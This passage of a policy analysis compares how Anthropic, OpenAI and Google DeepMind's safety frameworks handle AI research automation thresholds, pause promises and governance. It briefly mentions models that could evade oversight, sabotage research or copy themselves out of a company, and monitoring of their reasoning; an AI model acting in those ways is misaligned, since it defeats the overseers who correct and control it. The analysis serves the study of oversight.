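The halt clause is also absent from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. This framework treats self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control of a model, and allows continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. When introducing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. So the promise to halt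 remains in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary and which OpenAI can change through its own internal procedure.

### The decision procedure

Before deployment, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews the report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. It also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk.

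The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, decides how much money and staff the work gets, and can make decisions without the SAG. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process, so Leadership also has the final say on whether to keep the halt clause.

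*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the framework's provisions by how strongly they push people to act. It finds that the framework requests evaluations and safeguards but never strictly demands them, because the chief executive can bypass both. That standard is harsh, since few voluntary policies could stop a determined chief executive, but the paper is right that the SAG cannot block a decision.

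OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course, but it has to choose to step in. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand information. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's approval rule for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and doubts that the SAG or the board would object successfully.

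It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains.

Outsiders might not learn promptly that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major deployments, but the framework sets no deadline for announcing that an unreleased model has crossed one. In August, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it. If it instead kept a similar finding about automated research private until release, governments could lose much of their time to respond.

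### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and provide evidence that they are.

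*OpenAI's red line* calls this clause an escape hatch. Stein-Perlman is more favourable. He doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but thinks a public promise to do so is better than none. He also thinks the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

The clause makes most sense for weapons. If a terrorist can already get instructions for making a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give them. But each company that automates research adds its own chance of losing control of a model. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's automated research any safer, so OpenAI should rarely be able to argue that weaker safeguards add no meaningful risk. It would also struggle to confirm what a rival was doing, since companies automate research privately.

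But rivals can affect OpenAI's safeguards even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to meet the clause's conditions to do this, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a careless rival without telling the public.

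## What must Google DeepMind do when its thresholds are crossed?

Once a model reaches either of Google DeepMind's research automation thresholds, the company must approve a safety case before its staff use the model to automate AI research. That could slow development, because researchers would have to work without the model until then. But Google DeepMind doesn't need a safety case to keep training the model or to start on a successor, and it can satisfy its security rule by deciding that its existing security is adequate.

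These rules come from version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind published on 17 April and still listed as the latest version in July. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, uses the same kinds of thresholds.

### The acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model at a CCL could pose a severe risk if the company added no safeguards. Two of the CCLs concern AI research:

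| | Acceleration level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |
| Recommended security | SL3 | SL4, adopted by the whole field |

Google DeepMind doesn't define "substantially", so it could reasonably set its threshold at one and a half times the old rate of progress or at three times. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate to double, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires it to reach five times the 2024 pace.

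Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, the acceleration level describes something that has already happened. A new model, however capable, can't reach this level until people have used the model and progress has sped up.

The automation level depends on what a model can do, so testers could in principle detect that a model has reached it before the model is widely used. But "any team" is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could cross the threshold by replacing a small group that does routine work. If it means every team, the model must also replace the group with the hardest job. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces.

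Google DeepMind may judge whether a model has reached the research levels partly from its own records of how much AI is speeding up its work. For most dangers, a company has to worry that outsiders will get more out of its model than its own testers did, but Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Using internal records is sensible because no benchmark covers everything a research organisation does, but an outsider without them would struggle to check the result.

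### Why Google DeepMind recommends SL3 and SL4

Google DeepMind recommends SL3 security for the acceleration level because a thief with such a model could progress to more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities. That could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. The company doesn't recommend higher security because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into research workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would benefit less. It thinks this counts against security with "substantial innovation costs".

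This argument has some force, but SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, who may not be the most likely thieves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that most of the threats it considers from automated research involve well-resourced actors. A state that stole the weights might be able to build its own workflow around them, perhaps using the model itself.

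At the automation level, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 security, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. The company thinks the danger justifies slowing innovation, because someone with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time. This could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence.

Both recommendations are higher than the one for weapons and hacking, which is "Security Level 2+". That level is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For SL3, Google DeepMind suggests measures such as preventing anyone from accessing the weights on their own. For SL4, it suggests isolating the weights further and securing data centres better.

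These are only examples. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels without committing to the measures RAND lists for each, and RAND warns that its lists are not a complete standard. The company also doesn't estimate how much security measures would hinder innovation, so readers can't tell how large a slowdown in research it would accept for better security.

### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind must assess a new frontier model against the CCLs before first releasing it outside the company. It can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It reassesses later versions if they are meaningfully more capable.

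The company also promises to manage risks throughout development "as appropriate", but it sets no date for assessing a model that only its staff use. This weakens a research threshold, because a model can speed up research for months before release.

Google DeepMind makes the assessment using what it calls early warning evaluations. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person several hours. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and compared the results with human solutions. The company reasoned that a model that did badly on this narrow set of tasks was unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

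Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the CCL before the next assessment.

The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL has to grow as research speeds up. Suppose the company assesses its models every six months and sets the alert threshold six months of progress below the CCL. If a model only just reaches the alert threshold at one assessment and the pace of research then doubles, the company could reach the CCL three months before the next assessment. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes the gap too small.

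### What a response plan may contain

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, with help from experts inside and outside the company "as needed". It then draws up a response plan.

Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. The framework sets no deadline for the plan and no minimum list of actions.

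Moving the threshold can be reasonable. A test may turn out to be too easy, and a company that treated every false alarm as an emergency would soon have an incentive to set its thresholds too high. The problem is that the company also decides whether an alarm set off by its own model was false.

Google DeepMind has dealt with alerts in other fields. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for earlier models, which put it above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. But it completed none of the 13 harder challenges that simulated whole attacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the CCL, kept its safeguards in place, and judged the model acceptable to release.

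Google DeepMind's alert for biological and chemical weapons ended after the company changed how it assesses the risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold. The company then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on a biology benchmark. The new method may well be more accurate, and the company kept its safeguards as a precaution.

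### From safeguards to approval

Once a model reaches a research CCL, Google DeepMind needs security safeguards, which protect the weights, and deployment safeguards, which apply while people use the model. Deployment safeguards include limiting what the model can access, monitoring and auditing it, and training it to behave as intended.

Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, because it can't always predict what future models will need. This makes lead time more important. If the company waits until then to decide what its SL4 protection should include, it will start building some of that protection when it already needs it.

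Staff then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely people will use the model, how often it has misbehaved, and whether it might become more capable after the assessment. For weapons and hacking, they may also consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind does not list this factor for research CCLs, so its deployment safeguards avoid the main problem with OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals.

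When a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind must add a safety case to its assessment. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company needs this approval before an external release or a "high-risk internal deployment". Automating machine-learning research is one of its two examples of such a deployment.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments at the research levels because such deployments can also pose risks. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind most clearly requires approval before staff use a model to automate research.

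Some duties can start before a model reaches either research CCL. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Google DeepMind must periodically assess the risk that such a model is misaligned, including when staff use it for high-risk work. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

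*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes this earlier layer but criticises its definition as vague, saying it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The post describes this as arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

### The exemption for further development

Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards for external release and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development". So it can keep training a model that has reached a research CCL even if it cannot yet show that the model is safe to use.

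One reason for the exemption is that the company may need to train the model further to make it safe. If it had to stop all training, it couldn't correct the misbehaviour its tests had found. But the exemption also covers training that makes the model more capable.

This doesn't address one of Google DeepMind's own concerns about automated research, that AI could progress so fast that the people overseeing and governing it struggle to keep up. Deployment safeguards slow that progress only if they keep researchers from using the model or make it less useful to them.

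The framework also leaves unclear where development ends and deployment begins. It defines internal deployment as releasing a model to Google employees for internal use, but doesn't define further development. If an early version of a model debugs the code for its own next round of training, that is both development and automated research. The better reading is that this work needs approval, because the company itself gives automating research as an example of a high-risk deployment. If Google DeepMind classified it as development instead, much of the automated research could continue without a safety case.

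The acceleration level also creates a timing problem. A model reaches it only after people have used it to speed up research, so the use that needs approval has already begun. Read strictly, the rule would require researchers to stop using the model until the safety case is approved. The framework doesn't explain how to handle a deployment already under way.

### The security exceptions

The security condition does cover further development, so the framework doesn't treat the risk of continuing to train the model as acceptable unless Google DeepMind has met that condition. This could halt the loop more completely than any other rule in the framework, but unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't explicitly promise to halt.

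But Google DeepMind can meet the condition without reaching the recommended level. It may judge its security adequate, for example because its existing protection is at least as strong as that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". It may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, in which case it wouldn't need to protect them from theft.

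The comparison with other models could keep security low across the industry. If three companies had similar models at SL2, each could point to the other two as evidence that SL2 was adequate. All three could then continue, even though Google DeepMind recommends SL3 or SL4 for such models.

In its defence, the company argues that strong security does little for society unless the whole field adopts it. This is partly right about theft, since a thief who can't get one company's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. But Google DeepMind also gives another reason for security, which is that a model might copy itself out of the company. The argument is weaker there, because a rival's poor security doesn't make such an escape less likely.

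### A model at the acceleration level

Suppose Google DeepMind has an unreleased model that its researchers have used for several months. The company determines that AI progress has doubled as a result and that the model has reached the acceleration level. Its security is at Level 2+, below the recommended SL3, and it hasn't finished a safety case. If it judges its security adequate, the strict reading of the rules gives these results:

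| Activity | What happens before the safety case is approved |
|---|---|
| Training the model further | Continues |
| Training a successor without the model's help | Continues |
| Using the model to automate research | Stops |
| Using the model for low-risk office work | Continues |
| Releasing it to a few trusted testers | Waits |
| Releasing it to the public | Waits |

Researchers could go back to an older model while they waited for approval. If approval took six weeks and research returned to its earlier pace, the company would make six weeks of progress at the old rate instead of twelve. Once it had the newer model back, it could make up the lost progress in three weeks, so the successor would arrive about three weeks late. If staff had written the safety case after the alert threshold was reached and the company approved it on the day of the trigger, there would be no delay.

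If the company instead judged its security inadequate, all six activities might not be allowed. Training, using or releasing the model would each carry a risk that the framework doesn't treat as acceptable. Training a successor without the model's help might still be allowed until the successor reached a CCL, because the conditions apply to each model separately.

The wait before a public release would add little to this delay. Google has held back a release before. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would at first withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public.

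At the automation level, the same rules apply, but the recommended security level is SL4. The safety case would probably be harder to write, because the model would do the work of whole teams and fewer people would see each step. The company would also be more tempted to use the security exception, since it already says that SL4 must be a task for the whole field.

### Who decides, and what governments learn

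Google DeepMind doesn't name the people who make these decisions. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph describing legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both identify who makes the final decision, though the chief executive has most of the power at each company.

The GovAI author objects that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* doesn't make clear who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The author also notes that Google DeepMind doesn't specify when it will involve outside experts or what information they will receive. Google DeepMind did have outside testers examine whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research, but the framework doesn't guarantee them a role when a model reaches a CCL.

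This matters more at Google DeepMind than it would under a policy with fixed tests, because many of the company's rules require someone to judge whether acceleration is substantial, whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether security is adequate. The company says its decisions should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and sets no numerical limit on risk.

Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is inadequate or the company isn't following it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" examine the result.

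When a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind only "aims" to share relevant information with governments, where doing so would make frontier AI safer. This may include details of the model, test results and plans for safeguards. The company sets no deadline and does not promise to tell the public.

The word "unmitigated" excludes the case where governments would most need time to prepare. If the hypothetical model had an approved safety case and adequate security, Google DeepMind could consider its risk mitigated and tell no government that AI progress had doubled. Unless a law required more, officials might not learn of it until the company released the model with a safety report, months after its researchers had started using the model.

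## How have these obligations changed since 2023?

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to stop developing more powerful models if their safeguards fell behind. OpenAI still promises this, in weaker wording. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, less than nine months before announcing that it had met its research automation threshold. Google DeepMind never firmly promised to stop. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added duties for models that only their own staff use.

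Anthropic's older policies relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security would have had to stop states as well.

| Version | What triggers the duty | What the company must do | Must training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | No research threshold; the nearest is a model that can survive and copy itself | Move to the next ASL | Yes, until safeguards are ready |
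| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Replacing an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speeding up scaling | Stronger security, possibly ASL-4 or higher, and extra safety assurances | Yes, until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | Entry-level: ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. Acceleration: at least ASL-4 security | Yes, until security is ready |
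| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same, but ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Same |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments, red-teaming and Risk Reports | Only in two cases that depend on competitors |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | Same | Same |
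| Anthropic 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | Same | Same, with more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over external review | Same |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Same, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier rate | Same | Same |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | High: new machine-learning work on a real company codebase. Critical: fully autonomous AI research | High: tighter security, and no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: safeguards that lower the risk to High | At Critical, unless safeguards are in place |
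| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation or fivefold speed | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards during development | At Critical, until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Speeding up research, for example threefold, or automating all of it cheaply | Safeguards not yet matched to each level | Possibly; better tests are an alternative |
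| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | "Substantial" acceleration, or automating any team's work | SL3 or SL4 recommended; safety case before general release | Possibly; a hold is one option |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Same | Same, plus a safety case before large-scale internal use | No firm promise |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Same, plus a lower threshold for models that might evade oversight | Safety case before high-risk internal use | No explicit promise, though the security condition covers training |

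### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research, but it included a general promise to pause. When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of it.

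The promise always had an exception, which the second version made much broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

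Anthropic added its research threshold in that second version, in October 2024. So the pause for automated research depended on competitors from the beginning, even though the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic wanted the new threshold because rapid AI progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and address risks. It also thought automated AI research might be an early sign that AI would automate other fields. At the same time, it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a reason for stronger safeguards. That ability would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

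In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the research threshold in two. A model reached the first, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. This required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case about misaligned models. A model reached the second, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate scaling. This required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

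The split probably lowered the security required for the easier threshold. When Anthropic introduced the combined threshold, it said that either ability might require ASL-4 or higher.

Version 2.1 also set out how a pause would work. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't have it yet, the company would first look for an equally protective temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it couldn't find one, it would delete the weights. It would also monitor any new model during pretraining and pause the run once that model became as capable as the first. Training could resume once Anthropic had ASL-3 security in place and had established that it was sufficient.

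This pause would have slowed the development loop directly, because it applied to the successor as well as to the model that had crossed the threshold. But it depended only on security, so after Anthropic activated ASL-3 security in May 2025, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher would no longer trigger it. Anthropic would still have to make an affirmative case, but only the higher threshold was likely to cause a pause.

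Anthropic never fully defined the security it would need at that higher threshold. In 2023 it promised to write its ASL-4 measures before any model reached ASL-3. By March 2025 it was promising only to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. ASL-4 was still largely undefined when Anthropic abandoned the scheme.

### The February 2026 rewrite

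By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold. On 10 February, it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not. Uneasy about relying on that judgement alone, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The report served much the same purpose as an affirmative case.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the lower threshold, the affirmative case and the general promise to pause. The remaining research threshold applied to a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI notes that Anthropic already used this test for dramatic acceleration, so the higher threshold stayed about where it was. Security against state attackers, however, became a recommendation to the whole industry.

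GovAI also points out that the default has reversed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. This matters a lot when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because the old default was to pause and the new one is to continue.

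Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, governments were prioritising competitiveness over safety, and it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at higher levels.

Anthropic gives an example of ambiguity from biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

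Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

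Karnofsky also thought the goals were out of reach. Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company severely enough to have a similar effect.

He argues that ambitious but achievable goals work better. The ASL-3 requirement to resist jailbreaks got many teams with other priorities to work together, and he believes it produced stronger defences than Anthropic would otherwise have built. The distant ASL-4 goals led either to projects that were unlikely to succeed or to ordinary gradual improvement. His account is useful evidence about how companies behave, though he is defending his own policy.

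The removal mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The old policy would probably have then required at least ASL-4 security. If Karnofsky was right about how long that level of security would take to reach, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception for cases where competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it could keep training while it evaluated the implications.

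### Two redefinitions in five months

Anthropic has changed the remaining threshold twice since the rewrite. The February version was based on what a model could do. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with a test of whether AI progress had doubled or Anthropic expected it to. It also added a separate way to meet the threshold, which is having models that could replace the company's entire research staff.

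The April version replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest earlier rate. For example, suppose the fastest earlier rate was 6 units a year, but the rate would have fallen to 4 without AI's help. The threshold would be 8 units a year under the April definition and 12 under the July one.

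Another July edit also made the threshold harder to reach. The April version required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July version required that this seem likely. Anthropic explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if other factors kept offsetting the help from AI, there could be a strong argument that progress would continue at the same pace.

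That is a reasonable account of what self-improvement means, and it is clearer than February's wording. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, but by then the company had much less reason to avoid doing so.

### OpenAI: from safeguards in place to safeguards specified

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, covered AI research under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to copy itself or escape. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

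The 2025 framework made AI self-improvement a separate category and kept only the High and Critical levels. This made the research duties easier to find but weakened the one at High. In 2023, a model rated High for autonomy couldn't be released until safeguards reduced the risk. For a model rated High for self-improvement, security controls are the only thing the 2025 framework clearly requires.

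The Critical threshold also became harder to reach. In 2023, a model could qualify by doing AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a single improvement that made training twice as efficient. The 2025 framework requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration in AI progress that lasts for several months.

OpenAI's condition for continuing also became less strict. In 2023, OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place by the time a model reached the Critical level. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model wouldn't begin critically dangerous tasks unless told to. The 2025 halt clause requires OpenAI only to specify its safeguards.

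OpenAI also added its clause on less careful rivals in 2025. Overall, its research thresholds became more explicit and it kept its promise to stop, but its other duties at those thresholds became weaker or less certain.

### Google DeepMind: more control over use, less over training

Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, a model would reach the lower research threshold if its wide use could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 dropped the number, and the threshold now required progress to be "substantially" faster than in the past. This is vaguer, and it's unclear whether the threshold became higher or lower.

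The upper threshold became easier to reach. In 2024, a model had to automate the whole research process "at a fraction of human labor costs". Since 2025, it has only had to do the work of any research team at roughly the same cost as people. A model can therefore cross the threshold before it saves the company any money.

Google DeepMind's security recommendations became more specific. Its first framework described five security levels, the highest roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5, but didn't assign them to particular thresholds. Version 2.0 recommended SL3 for accelerating AI research and SL4 for fully automating it. Google DeepMind still recommends both levels, although it can now proceed with less if it judges its security adequate.

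Duties on internal use also became stricter. In 2024, Google DeepMind suggested monitoring large internal deployments as part of one set of safeguards. Version 2.0 of its framework required an approved safety case before general release, and version 3.0 extended that requirement to large-scale internal use at the research thresholds. Among the three companies, this is probably the clearest example of tightening a duty that could slow the development loop.

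Its commitment to stopping, by contrast, became weaker. The 2024 framework said that if a model reached an early warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or use other measures such as more precise tests. Either way, it had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Under version 2.0, a response plan might include a hold, and version 3.1 doesn't explicitly promise one.

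Google DeepMind also ties its tests less closely to training than it used to. In 2024 it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Now its only fixed deadline for testing is the first external release of a new frontier model.

Anthropic relaxed its own testing schedule in October 2024, from every three months to every six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time for thorough tests. Less frequent testing may produce more reliable results, but it leaves less time to respond, especially as research speeds up.

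### Do commitments weaken as they come close to applying?

Anthropic's timing is consistent with the charge. The company removed its lower research threshold two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. When the company removed its promise to pause, its leadership thought the higher thresholds might be less than two years away.

Karnofsky denies that high risk or a recent change in politics prompted the rewrite. He had been pushing for it for about a year and wishes it had come sooner. He also argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies, and that the last moment "could be relatively soon". He thus concedes that Anthropic changed the commitment before it applied because he expected that following it would be a mistake.

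Anthropic says that specifying controls for future models is "overly rigid", and that it prefers to ask what a good safety argument would have to show. That is a good reason to replace the ASL lists, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic now promises to pause only when it has a clear lead. It could have promised to pause in every case until it had a good safety argument.

Imprecise thresholds don't fully explain the removal either. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as having crossed the threshold, as the old policy required. Anthropic replies that a pause based on ambiguous evidence wouldn't persuade anyone else to act, and Karnofsky thinks people would mostly see it as crying wolf. Anthropic's argument depends on what competitors and governments would do.

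The case for dropping the pause therefore rests mainly on competition. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. But Anthropic already had an exception for that situation. He opposed using it because he doubted that doing so would cause productive alarm, and thought it would teach other companies that they could discard their commitments once they became inconvenient. Critics think dropping the pause taught them the same lesson.

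Many of those critics had understood the promise as binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was also posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. One commenter there reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the promise was binding, and another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic's own 2023 description of the pause supports the critics.

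The same discussion raised the more general objection that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise treats the rewrite as a question of trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, went further in a comment reproduced in the piece's LessWrong discussion, saying he had been right to call the policy empty.

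The policy did produce better safeguards against jailbreaks, so "empty" is too strong. But Anthropic gave up relatively little to build them, so the policy's record is much weaker evidence that a company will keep a promise when doing so means losing months or years of progress.

Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits, because circumstances change quickly and a bad commitment can divert effort from better safety work. This approach is reasonable for technical details but works less well for a promise to stop, which is meant to hold even when the company would prefer to continue. GovAI suggests some firmer commitments that would be less burdensome than a pause, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

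The charge fits OpenAI less well. It weakened its wording in April 2025, more than a year before it concluded that any model had reached Critical. When it became concerned about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, it slowed training. That is also some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that such a policy would not lead any leading company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's promised revision of the framework will be another test, because it must decide whether to keep the halt clause now that it knows what it loses by slowing down.

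## Have any of these thresholds been crossed?

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research automation threshold. OpenAI found in September that its GPT-6 Astra model was below High, the lower of its two thresholds. In October, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon was below both of that company's research levels.

### Anthropic: no in August, yes in November

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, found that the company had not met the threshold by either route. Anthropic judged that AI couldn't replace its whole research staff, and that senior researchers were especially hard to replace.

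Part of the evidence was CoBench, a test made from problems that Anthropic had run into internally and already solved. It measures how often a model finds a problem's root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model known only as Model 2.

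Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So customers might never use the best research model in the report, and a company that tested its models only before release would not have tested it.

On the acceleration route, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code the company merged. But Anthropic's Opus models were still on their earlier trend line on a general index of capabilities. The Mythos models were several months ahead of that trend, but Anthropic believed AI assistance hadn't caused the jump.

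Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points on the index, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train it for a wide range of general skills. If so, an improvement in research ability might not show up on a general index until the model had helped build its successors.

Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had the same problem in February, when, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its determination rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff.

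The November announcement doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, because Anthropic based the announcement partly on future models and still doubted that Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. But METR had thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, they did so almost four months before the November announcement.

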